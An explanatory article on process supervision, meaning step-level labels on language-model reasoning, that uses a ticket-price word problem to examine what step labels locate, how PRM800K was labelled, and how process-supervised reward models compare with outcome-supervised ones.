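# Step-level feedback and the location of errors in reasoning chains

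## What step-level feedback is and what it is said to locate

Step-level feedback, which much of the research literature calls process supervision, is a way of grading a language model's written reasoning by marking each step right or wrong. When developers want a model to solve a mathematics problem, they usually have it write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. The marks on these steps can help someone repair the solution, and they can also be used to train models. Marking each step takes more labour than grading only the final answer, and the usual argument for doing it is that the marks show where the reasoning went wrong.

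In a long solution, many steps can go wrong, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong too. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a mathematical comparison of AI reasoning with factory inspection, calculates that if each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent chance of being right, all 100 will be right only about 37 per cent of the time.

### Steps, labels and reward models

Take a small problem. Adult tickets cost $12 and child tickets $8, and 30 people pay $296 in all. How many of them are adults? Suppose a model answers in five lines:

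1. Let a be the number of adults, so there are 30 − a children.
2. Then 12a + 8(30 − a) = 296.
3. Expanding the bracket, 12a + 240 − a = 296.
4. So 11a = 56.
5. So a ≈ 5.09.

The correct answer is 14. The model's error is in line 3, where it multiplied the 30 by 8 but did not multiply the a by 8. The algebra in lines 4 and 5 is correct, but it starts from the wrong equation in line 3.

Each of these lines is a step, a part of a written solution that a grader judges on its own. A step is usually a line or a short paragraph. The problem together with all the steps up to a given point is a prefix. The prefix that ends at step 2 is correct, and every longer prefix contains the slip. How a solution is divided into steps is partly a matter of choice, and it limits how precisely a grader can mark an error. If the model had gone straight from line 2 to "so 11a = 56", a grader could have marked that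 line wrong, but the mark would have covered both an expansion and a subtraction.

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. For the ticket solution, that is a single mark, "wrong". Process supervision marks every step, or at least every step up to the first bad one. Emadi writes the result as R and the validity of each step as r₁, r₂ and so on, with 1 for a success or a valid step and 0 otherwise. Under outcome supervision the learner gets the full text of the solution and R, and process supervision adds the r's. If success requires every step to be right, then R is the product of the r's, so a single 0 makes R equal to 0. In the ticket solution, R = 0 alone means that the first error could be at any of five steps, while the step marks show which one it is.

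Checking only the final answer is a looser rule than that product. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a model's solution to a problem about how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got 12, which is right. Process supervision catches the false statement about days, but outcome supervision gives the solution full marks.

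People cannot mark everything a model writes, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score new solutions. They can use its scores to pick the best of many attempts at a problem, and to guide reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce higher-scoring attempts more often. An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from marks on final results, and a process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from marks on steps. In the set-up of Uesato and colleagues, both kinds learn to predict a label after every step, which makes them easy to compare. The ORM's label records whether the final answer is correct, and the PRM's label records whether the steps so far are correct. For the ticket solution, all five of the ORM's labels would be "incorrect", even though steps 1 and 2 contain no errors. The PRM's labels would be "correct" for steps 1 and 2 and "incorrect"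 from step 3 onwards.

The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of a sequence deserve credit or blame for its result, and it is much older than language models. In Emadi's example from manufacturing, a semiconductor wafer fails its final test, and any of a hundred earlier fabrication steps may have caused the defect. Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case just like the ticket solution, with five steps and a logical error in the third. Training on the outcome alone might penalise the whole sequence, including the good steps. An ORM can still learn which kinds of line tend to precede wrong answers, because across many solutions, sound lines appear in successes more often than faulty ones do. However, Emadi proves that, in a simplified model of such chains, the number of examples needed to judge a step from final results alone grows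 exponentially with the number of steps between it and the end.

### The claim and its two readings

The case for supervising process began with benefits other than locating errors. In *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that process supervision works for long-range tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe, and that it leaves no outcome measure for a system to game. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task. They used grade-school word problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers.

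The claim that step-level feedback locates errors comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which reported a clear advantage for step labels on harder mathematics. The paper states that process supervision gives more precise feedback because it "specifies the exact location of any errors that occur". Taken literally, this overstates what the labels contain. The team chose to supervise each solution only up to its first incorrect step, so a solution with three independent mistakes gets one location. The label also doesn't include a diagnosis. In the ticket solution, it would mark line 3 as bad, but someone would still have to spot the missing factor of 8.

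With those limits, the sentence could mean two things. The first is that step labels show the learner, meaning the reward model or whatever else trains on them, where the error is. Lightman and colleagues argue for this, pointing out that outcome and process supervision both reveal that a wrong solution contains at least one mistake, but only process supervision also reveals where. They add that most of a model's attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking another one wrong teaches little, while a step label also shows how many of the opening steps were correct. They believe that easier credit assignment explains their results. As a statement about what the labels contain, this reading is close to true by definition, provided the labels are right, but experiments are needed to show how much the extra information improves a trained model.

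The other reading is that working through a solution step by step helps the person marking it find the error. This may well be true, since five short lines look easier to check than one dense paragraph, but the first reading doesn't support it. A step label contains the error's location because somebody found it and wrote it down. Emadi is explicit that the whole text of the solution is visible under either kind of supervision, and that what is missing is the verdict on each step. That verdict has to come from a human expert or from a formal verifier, a program that checks each inference against fixed logical rules. Xiao and Zhu compare process supervision to a teacher who points at line 3 of a student's algebra and tells the student that the logic broke down there. The comparison describes well what the student receives, but it doesn't explain how the teacher found the mistake.

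Lightman and colleagues claim only that the two kinds of supervision take similar human labelling effort when step-level labelling stops at the first mistake. They reason that a person without an easily checked final answer can establish whether a solution is correct only by looking for its first mistake. When the final answer is easy to check, however, detecting an error (saying that the solution contains one) takes less work than localising it (naming the step). In the ticket problem, anyone can see that 5.09 is not a possible number of people, so detection takes only a glance at the last line, while localisation still requires going back through the algebra.

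Two other remarks in these papers resemble the second reading but do not make the same claim. Lightman and colleagues call process supervision easier for humans to interpret, and Uesato and colleagues write that it facilitates human understanding because it selects for reasoning steps that people can follow. If so, models trained this way will write more readable solutions, which is a benefit, but it does not help a labeller find the error in a bad solution she already has. In the same passage, Uesato and colleagues say that process-based approaches tend to demand more human understanding than outcome-based ones. Evidence for or against the second reading would have to come from measuring how often and how fast people find the faulty line with and without the division into steps, not from the accuracy of a reward model.

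### First wrong step, exposure step and decisive step

"Where the reasoning went wrong" is ambiguous, as the ticket problem shows. The first wrong step is the earliest step that is false or invalid, given the problem and the steps before it. Here that is step 3. Step 4 also gives a false equation, but only because it follows from step 3. Most work on locating errors aims to find the first wrong step. In ProcessBench, a standard test of this skill, a model must either name that step or declare the whole solution correct, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes it.

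The exposure step is the earliest step at which a given checker notices that something is wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds an error-finding method on the difference between where an error enters a solution and where it becomes observable. A checker who redoes the algebra line by line stops at step 3, which is both the first wrong step and her exposure step. A checker who reads only for plausibility accepts the expansion in step 3, which looks much like a correct one, and stops at step 5 because it gives a fraction of a person. If she marks step 5 as the error, she marks a line whose arithmetic is correct.

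If the takings are $284 instead of $296 and the model makes the same slip, step 3 becomes 12a + 240 − a = 284, step 4 becomes 11a = 44, and step 5 gives a = 4. The right answer is 11, but 4 looks plausible because it is a whole number smaller than 30. A checker who reads for plausibility now has no exposure step, and she passes the solution. A more careful reader might put the answer back into the problem and find that 4 adults and 26 children would pay $256. She would know at step 5 that the solution had failed, but would still have to find the step where it went wrong. The first wrong step is step 3 in both versions, but whether a casual reader notices an error depends on the takings, which have nothing to do with the mistake.

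Models used as checkers can also get better at detecting faulty solutions while flagging a step too late more often. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports an experiment in which giving model monitors the answer cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 0.383 to 0.165. The monitors also identified the exact step of the first error more often, but the share of faulty solutions in which they flagged a step after it rose from 0.209 to 0.347. A score that counts any flag on a faulty solution as a success would not show this increase in late flags.

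The decisive step is the step whose replacement would have turned the failed result into a success. To find it, one keeps the prefix before the suspect step, replaces that step with a different one, and lets the model continue. Each new continuation from a chosen prefix is a rollout. In the ticket solution, correcting step 3 to 12a + 240 − 8a = 296 leads by ordinary algebra to 4a = 56 and a = 14. No later step that follows from the original step 3 can fix the result, so the decisive step in this solution is also the first wrong step.

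The first wrong step and the decisive step can differ. The face-mask solution has a first wrong step but no decisive one, because its result did not fail. Uesato and colleagues' instructions to annotators used the term "major mistake" for both: a step that expressed something incorrect, or one after which the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. These two criteria can apply to different steps. Suppose the model had opened its ticket solution by remarking that 30 is a multiple of 4. The remark is false, so it would be the first wrong step, but nothing later depends on it, and correcting it would leave the answer at 5.09. The expansion would still be the decisive step. A labeller who stopped at the first incorrect step, as in the data of Lightman and colleagues, would mark the remark and never reach the expansion.

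## How labellers find and mark the first wrong step

Lightman and colleagues trained their process-supervised reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in model-written solutions. They released the data with the labellers' instructions, so readers can see how the labellers were told to mark each step.

### The PRM800K procedure

The problems came from MATH, a dataset considerably harder than grade-school word problems, and a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The team had trained this model to put each step on its own line, so line breaks marked the boundaries between steps. A labeller saw the problem, its correct final answer and the model's solution, and marked each line positive, neutral or negative.

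The instructions, as Lightman and colleagues summarise them, define a neutral step as one that is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. In the ticket solution, steps 1 and 2 would be positive because each is correct and advances the solution. A line saying that there are two kinds of ticket would be neutral. Step 3 would be negative because its expansion is wrong.

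A labeller could therefore mark a true step negative. For example, a line that combined six lines of algebra could be correct but negative because it was hard to check. The paper's main text describes neutral differently from the instructions, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. By that description, trying a = 0, then a = 1, then a = 2 would be neutral. Under the instructions, a labeller who thought this an unreasonable way to proceed would mark it negative, and the marking would stop at a line that contains no error. The team could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad, and the choice made little difference to the reward model's results. PRM800K therefore records the first step that a labeller would not accept, which may not be the first wrong step.

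Lightman and colleagues gave labellers the final answer because it sometimes helps a labeller clear up her own misunderstanding, but withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one path. For example, the ticket problem can also be solved by pricing all 30 tickets at the child rate, which gives $240, then dividing the remaining $56 by the $4 difference in price to get 14 adults. A labeller with that solution beside her might be slow to accept a correct line of algebra that has no counterpart in it. Uesato and colleagues, by contrast, showed their annotators the reference solution.

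A labeller who knows the answer can also check her own work. If she has accepted all five lines of the ticket solution and then compares 5.09 with 14, she knows that she has missed an error. She may still mark the error too late, because flagging step 5 explains the mismatch as well as flagging step 3 does. In the experiment from *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, model monitors flagged errors late in this way more often when researchers gave them the answer.

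The project had two phases, and people searched finished solutions for an error only in the second. In phase 1, the model generated several candidates for the next step and the labeller marked each one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If every candidate was negative, the labeller could write a step herself. Mistakes had little chance to spread, and 85.1 per cent of phase 1 solutions ended correctly. But the work was cumbersome, and many of the candidates repeated one another. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. Others needed constant human supervision because the model kept producing negative steps. Lightman and colleagues collected about 40,000 labels this way, roughly 5 per cent of the final dataset, before changing the method.

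In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelling of each solution ended at the first negative step. Because labels on obviously bad solutions are less valuable, the team also began selecting what they call convincing wrong-answer solutions, which reached a wrong final answer but which their current best reward model rated highly. Unless the automatic grading was faulty, the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The team repeated this for ten rounds and retrained the reward model between rounds.

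As a result, only 13.2 per cent of phase 2 solutions reached the correct answer. Labellers could therefore usually tell from the answer that a solution had failed before reading it, but they still had to locate errors that a model had already missed. They marked 74.1 per cent of phase 2 steps as correct, because a failed solution can contain many correct steps before its first mistake.

For quality control, researchers took a set of solutions and marked which steps a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. This allowed more than one acceptable answer, which is sensible because experts sometimes disagree about which step is wrong. Before phase 2, every prospective labeller did 30 of these problems, and the team admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75 per cent of the time. In each later round, the team randomly mixed another 10 to 20 control problems into the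 ordinary work. They used the results to remove labellers whose quality had slipped too far and to write teaching material about common mistakes.

The labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The team then discarded quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeller could not complete, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or just under eleven per solution. Uesato and colleagues had earlier built a dataset about one-eightieth of that size, with 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. They collected duplicate labels on 20 per cent of solutions, then dropped annotators who agreed poorly with others and problems that annotators had flagged as ambiguous, which removed about a fifth of their data.

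### Why marking stops at the first wrong step

Suppose the labeller had continued past step 3 of the ticket solution. Step 4, "so 11a = 56", follows from the equation in step 3 but is false of the problem, because with 14 adults 11a would be 154. One careful labeller could mark it right because the inference is valid, another could mark it wrong because the equation is untrue, and further checking would not settle the disagreement. Conversely, if step 4 had been "so 4a = 56", it would be true of the problem and would lead to the right answer, but it wouldn't follow from step 3. When every earlier line is true, a line that validly follows from them is also true. After a wrong step, a valid inference can produce a false line, so "is this step correct?" no longer has one clear meaning.

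Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, get round this by labelling prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is correct if it contains no logical error and incorrect if it contains at least one. They write y for this label, with 0 for a prefix free of errors and 1 for a prefix with an error in it, which is the reverse of Emadi's convention for steps. Nothing that a model adds at the end of a prefix can remove an error already inside it, so the label can go from 0 to 1 but never back:

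yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ

The five labels for the ticket solution are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The label of the whole solution is the largest of these, 1, and the first wrong step is the third, where the labels change from 0 to 1.

These labels stay fixed even where the labels of individual steps are unclear. In Emadi's notation, where rₜ is 1 for a valid step, the prefix label is

yₜ = 1 − r₁r₂…rₜ

In the ticket solution r₃ is 0, so the product is 0 from step 3 onwards, whether the labeller sets r₄ to 1 because the inference is valid or to 0 because the equation is false. Prefix labels therefore carry less information than independent right-or-wrong marks. Five independent marks can form 32 patterns, but five prefix labels can form only six, since the first error is either at one of the five steps or nowhere. The position of the first wrong step determines all the prefix labels. Uesato and colleagues relied on this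 when they asked annotators for only the first major mistake and filled in "incorrect" for every step after it. Lightman and colleagues left the later steps unlabelled.

Jia and colleagues credit Lightman and colleagues with the point that steps after the first mistake have no well-defined correctness. Lightman and colleagues give different reasons for stopping at the first mistake. They say that marking later steps would have increased process supervision's information advantage over outcome supervision, making the two harder to compare fairly. They also argue that stopping there keeps the human labour similar for both, a claim the next part examines.

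Labellers can continue past the first error if they have a rule for what to ignore. For *ROSCOE* (2022), a suite of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, five expert annotators marked each step for several types of error. When checking arithmetic, they were to consider the current step in isolation and disregard problems carried over from earlier steps. Under that rule, step 4 of the ticket solution has no arithmetic error. The rule is useful for counting separate mistakes, because annotators can mark a second one that PRM800K's labellers would never reach. It is less useful for deciding how much of a solution a reader can rely on, because annotators can leave a false equation unmarked.

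Prefix correctness also differs from a prefix's chance of success. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains reward models to predict the finished response's score at every point in the response, and cautions that this expected outcome is not the intrinsic quality of the text so far. One test response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 where the 8 should be. The predicted score dropped sharply at the 10 and then partly recovered as the later numbers came out right, whereas a prefix label would change to 1 at the 10 and stay there.

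Treating an error as permanent is awkward when a model corrects itself. If the ticket solution had a sixth line, "wait, the 8 should multiply the a as well", and then reached 14, a strict reading would still count every prefix from step 3 onwards as incorrect. Jia and colleagues limit their main definition to reasoning without self-correction and handle backtracking separately.

### Whether locating the error costs more labour

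To test the equal-labour argument, suppose two labellers check the same solution without a reference answer. Ann judges only whether the solution is right, while Ben marks its steps. If it is right, both must read every line. If it is wrong and Ann reads from the top, she finds the mistake at the same line as Ben, and his only extra work is to note which line it was.

Judging whole responses can take a lot of time. For the benchmark in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students marked whether each model response contained an error. They had to read each input and response carefully and in full, and the work took about 90 hours, or six minutes a case. This supports the part of the argument about Ann, but nobody in the project named the wrong step, as Ben does, so the figure can't show that naming it would have added almost no work.

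Ann can also finish sooner because she can stop at any mistake. In the ticket solution, the 5.09 adults are enough to tell her it is wrong, while Ben has to go back to step 3 to find the first error. Labellers for PRM800K had to do more than mark steps right or wrong, as Ben does. To choose between positive and neutral, they had to decide whether a correct line makes progress, which isn't necessary for judging the solution as a whole.

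The argument fails when a program can check the final answer, as was the case in Lightman and colleagues' own experiments. A computer can grade answers to MATH problems, so the team could train its outcome-supervised reward model on automatic labels, with a training set about ten times larger than PRM800K, but people had to label the steps. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that most MATH answers are easy to check, but expect this to change in more complex domains. Their argument is best read as a prediction about those domains, because it doesn't describe the work required for their own two kinds of label.

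*MR-GSM8K* (2023) is a benchmark that tests models as graders of grade-school mathematics. Its procedure automatically marks any solution with a wrong final answer as incorrect, so annotators don't have to judge whether these solutions are correct. They find the first wrong step and write down what caused the error and what the correct reasoning would have been.

When the final answer is right, the annotators for *MR-GSM8K* have to review the entire reasoning path, because a right answer can follow a false step, as the face-mask solution showed. Checking that the reasoning is sound takes about as much reading as finding its first flaw, so the equal-labour argument applies to these solutions even in a field with checkable answers. The argument is weaker when the grader only wants to know whether the result is wrong, because finding that out can take almost no work.

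### Whether steps make the error easier for a person to find

Dividing a solution into steps may help the labeller, because she can check a step without knowing how to solve the problem. To check step 3 of the ticket solution, for example, she needs only step 2 and the rule for expanding a bracket, and can ignore the other lines. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used annotators without domain expertise for four of its five tasks. They followed written guidelines, marked each step right or wrong, and skipped everything after the first wrong step. At least three people labelled each solution.

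Local checks miss some errors. Suppose the model had swapped the two prices in step 2 and written 8a + 12(30 − a) = 296. Every later line could follow correctly and give a = 16, and the labeller would see the mistake only by comparing step 2 with the problem. An omission is even harder to find this way because there is no faulty line to look at.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested how the way a solution is displayed affects how well people find errors in it. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and excluded four whose average time per question was under 20 or over 400 seconds. The remaining 125 each reviewed ten solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different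 type of planted error, such as a miscalculation, a wrong unit conversion or a missing step. The solutions had four to seven steps, and there was no time limit. Students judged each solution correct or incorrect and, if they chose incorrect, typed in the step where the error occurred.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. The baseline showed the reasoning as ordinary paragraphs of text. The second display split the same text into blocks that the student stepped through one at a time, with colours marking each quantity wherever it appeared. The third showed the reasoning as lines of pseudo-code, and the fourth as a graph with lines connecting the quantities to the results that depend on them. The three interactive displays also kept the problem and a short summary of it in a panel beside the solution.

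| Display | Correct verdict on the solution | Exact step of the error | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, students with any of the interactive displays named the exact step significantly more often than students with plain text. The difference was barely significant for highlighted text (p = 0.045) and much stronger for the graph (p < 0.001). No two displays differed significantly in time. Zhou and colleagues also report an overall test across the four displays for each of the three measures, but they give the same result each time (H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical values, so at least two are probably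 misprints, and the pairwise comparisons are safer to rely on.

The column for exact steps deserves more weight than the column for verdicts. Since nine of the ten solutions were wrong, a student who called every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90 per cent on verdicts, more than the average for any display. Naming the right step by luck is much harder. We also learn little about false alarms, because each student saw only one correct solution. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio so that they could cover all nine error types in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, and argue that a balanced set of 18 questions would have tired people out. They found no significant difference in verdicts between displays for any single error type, though such differences would be hard to detect with only one question of each type per student.

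It's also unclear which feature of the displays helped, because they combined colours, a side panel, a problem summary and playback buttons. Moving through the solution one step at a time is the feature closest to step-level marking, but the pseudo-code display did not hide the other steps, and students who used it located errors about as well as those with highlighted text. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the problems were easy for undergraduates. They reply that checking a solution is a different task from solving the problem, which is fair, but a labeller who can solve the problem herself has a way to find the error that she may lack on harder material.

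The study also doesn't test whether working step by step helps people find errors, because every student worked with steps. Even the plain-text version set out its reasoning step by step, and all four groups had to name a step whenever they judged a solution incorrect. No group saw an undivided solution or gave only an overall verdict, so the experiment only compares ways of presenting a divided solution. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a newer experiment on displays, has a more careful response form. Participants can choose "No error", a particular step or "I cannot determine", and detection and localisation are scored separately against planted errors.

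A short search found no experiment that compares step feedback with outcome feedback from human labellers on the same reasoning chains. In such an experiment, one group of labellers would judge each solution as a whole and another would mark the steps of the same solutions, with and without the final answer. The experiment would measure time and errors in both groups.

The nearest comparisons come from other kinds of text. In *LongEval* (2023), annotators judged whether long summaries were faithful to their sources, rating either the whole summary or each small unit of it. They agreed with one another more when they judged the units. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts assessed answers to clinical questions. Their agreement on correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.90 and 0.88 in two fine-grained settings and 0.74 with a coarse three-point rating. On relevance, agreement was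 higher with the coarse rating (0.71) than in the fine-grained settings (0.32 and 0.29).

Marking errors in reasoning is more like judging correctness than relevance, so these results give some support to the idea that smaller units help. But annotators can agree on a wrong mark, and their agreement on units does not show whether anyone traced an error to its source. A step in a solution also depends on the lines before it for its meaning, unlike many of the statements in a summary, which a reader can judge separately.

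## What a marked step adds when training a reward model

When a program can check final answers, step labels cost far more than outcome labels, so they are worth buying only if they produce a better reward model. Lightman and colleagues' argument about credit assignment implies that they will, especially on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

### How many bits the location adds

Lightman and colleagues put no number on this advantage, but some illustrative arithmetic can. Suppose a model writes eight-step solutions to hard problems and 90 per cent of them are wrong. Suppose also that the first wrong step is equally likely to be any of the eight. Information theory measures a label in bits, according to how hard it was to predict: a label with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A "wrong" label here carries only 0.15 bits, because wrong solutions are so common, and a "right" label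 carries 3.32. The average outcome label therefore carries

0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits

A label for the first wrong step includes the same verdict. When the solution is wrong, it also picks out one of eight equally likely steps, which is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits. On average it carries

0.47 + 0.9 × 3 ≈ 3.17 bits

or nearly seven times as much. The same calculation for easier and harder problems shows how the ratio depends on the failure rate:

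| Share of solutions that are wrong | Outcome label | First-wrong-step label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 2.50 bits | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 3.17 bits | 6.8 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 3.05 bits | 38 |

The ratio rises mainly because the outcome label becomes almost worthless. The step label's own content changes much less.

These figures assume that the labels contain no errors. Suppose the labeller always judges the whole solution correctly, but names the true first wrong step only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. The location then carries about 1.28 bits instead of 3, and the average information per label falls from 3.17 bits to 1.62. Systematic errors can do harm that this measure does not capture. If a labeller habitually marked the step after the first wrong one, her labels would still be informative to anyone who knew of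 the habit, but a reward model trained on them would learn to approve wrong steps and reject steps that validly follow from them.

The calculation also assumes that a solution succeeds only if every step is right, and that errors don't cluster in predictable places. It doesn't account for the text of the solution. A reward model that already detects that step 3 is false learns little from a label on it, so 3.17 bits is a rough upper limit on the information the label adds.

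### How the reward models learn and score

Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict at every token (a word or fragment of a word) the verdict on the whole solution, but at test time they used only the prediction at the last token. The PRM predicts the labeller's mark for each step after that step's last token. Each prediction is a single token, so the team could train the PRM like an ordinary language model, and one pass over a solution scores all its steps.

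Training lowers a penalty for bad predictions. If z is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the probability of "correct" that the PRM assigns, a common form of the penalty for that step is

−[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) averages the penalty over the steps up to and including the first wrong one. Lightman and colleagues' PRM applies the same idea with three labels instead of two. Suppose an untrained PRM gives every line of the ticket solution a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 at each of steps 1 and 2 and 2.30 at the faulty expansion in step 3, so training mainly lowers the probability given to step 3. Steps 4 and 5 incur no penalty because they have no labels. An ORM that predicted 0.9 throughout would incur a penalty of 2.30 at every step,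 including the two sound ones.

Choosing between solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and call the result the probability that every step is correct. This makes sense because the PRM trains only on steps whose predecessors the labeller accepted, so each score estimates the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. The alternative is to use the lowest step score. If the five lines of the ticket solution scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, the product would be 0.12 and the minimum 0.30.

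Multiplying step scores puts long solutions at a disadvantage. Twenty steps at 0.97 each give a product of 0.54, while a four-step solution with three steps at 0.97 and a doubtful one at 0.70 gives 0.64 and ranks higher. Scoring each solution by its lowest step would instead favour the longer one, by 0.97 to 0.70. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge the product's bias, but it made little difference to their results. They tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral labels first as good and then as bad, and all four combinations gave solve rates between 77.4 and 78.2 per cent on the test problems.

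Later studies mostly found that the method of combining step scores into one score for the solution matters little. Lee and colleagues found marginal differences between the minimum, average, product and last step's score, with the minimum slightly ahead. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step's score did marginally better than the product. Using only the last score is reasonable if the PRM has learned to judge prefixes, because the last prefix is the whole solution.

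### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

For their main test, Lightman and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems kept out of training. The reward model scored the solutions, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one for each problem. This procedure is called best-of-N, where N is the number of solutions. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common answer and needs no reward model.

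| Method of selection | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.6% |
| ORM | 72.4% |
| PRM | 78.2% |

The PRM led the ORM by 29 problems out of 500. It led at every value of N, and the gap widened as N grew. More solutions give a reward model more chances to find a correct one, but also more chances to pick a wrong one that looks convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM did slightly worse as N increased, while the PRM did not. The PRM led in the other four fifths too. An explanation based on hard problems doesn't directly predict a lead on easy ones, though what a PRM learns from errors in hard problems may well help it on easy ones.

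Best-of-N tests how well a PRM selects solutions, not how well it locates errors. A PRM that gave step 5 of the ticket solution a low score, because 5.09 isn't a possible number of people, would reject the solution as effectively as one that gave step 3 the low score. The 78.2 per cent is therefore evidence that step labels help train a reward model, but it doesn't show how often the trained model would identify the step containing the error. The PRM also missed some errors. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, a solution gives the number of ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour as five. There are ten, because one of them has two matching balls to choose from, but the PRM accepted the wrong count, which looks reasonable.

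The team also tested the methods on questions from recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from the AMC10 and AMC12 mathematics competitions. The exams came out after the team compiled the pre-training data, so the model could not have memorised them. This time each method chose among 100 solutions.

| Exam | Problems | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
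|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The paper's text gives the total as 224 problems, but the exams add up to 234. The PRM won on every exam, and the ORM lost to plain majority voting on all three AP subjects. But the samples are small. In calculus, the PRM beat majority voting by three problems.

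These results don't isolate the effect of the kind of supervision, because the two models' training data also differed in amount and selection. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which contains mostly convincing wrong-answer solutions. The ORM learned from 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger that shares no solutions with PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues chose this set to make the ORM as strong as they could. Training it on PRM800K alone would have been problematic because so few of those solutions are correct, and mixing PRM800K with random samples brought no improvement. The two models also differ in what counts as correct, since the automatic check that labels the ORM's solutions accepts any with the right final answer.

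### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An ORM's training data would label the face-mask solution correct because its final answer is right, even though it puts two days in a day. Each such case trains the ORM to give a high score to a false line. A PRM could therefore do better either because its labels locate the errors in failed solutions or because they don't mark a solution as good when it reaches the right answer by luck.

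Models can often reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and different experts reviewed each annotation in three rounds. The models got 117 answers right, but the annotators judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6 per cent of those. The rate was 53.8 per cent for preliminary rounds of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad, 57.7 per cent for problems from a public training collection, and zero for the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

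The annotators applied a strict standard that counted guessing as an error, including spotting a pattern in a few examples without proving that it holds. The figure therefore covers gaps in the argument as well as false statements. The paper's introduction reports that 57.7 per cent of solutions from the training collection contain flaws, but its results table gives 57.7 per cent as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning. The table's counts are consistent with one another, so the error is probably in the introduction.

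*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for an easier mix of problems and a smaller model, 26.28 per cent of correct responses contained flawed reasoning. This figure is less secure because Anthropic's model Claude judged the reasoning, rather than a person. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It begins by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine. The deductions that follow have no basis, but the final answer of two weighings is correct.

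Ye and colleagues also give a short formula that helps explain why hard problems suffer most. Let α be the chance that the reasoning is valid, and ε the chance that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the share of right answers is

α + ε(1 − α)

and the second term is the lucky ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 5 per cent. If half of all reasoning is valid, lucky solutions make up about 5 per cent of the right answers. If only a tenth is valid, they make up 31 per cent, although luck is no more frequent than before. On hard problems, then, "wrong" labels carry little information and "right" labels are often misleading.

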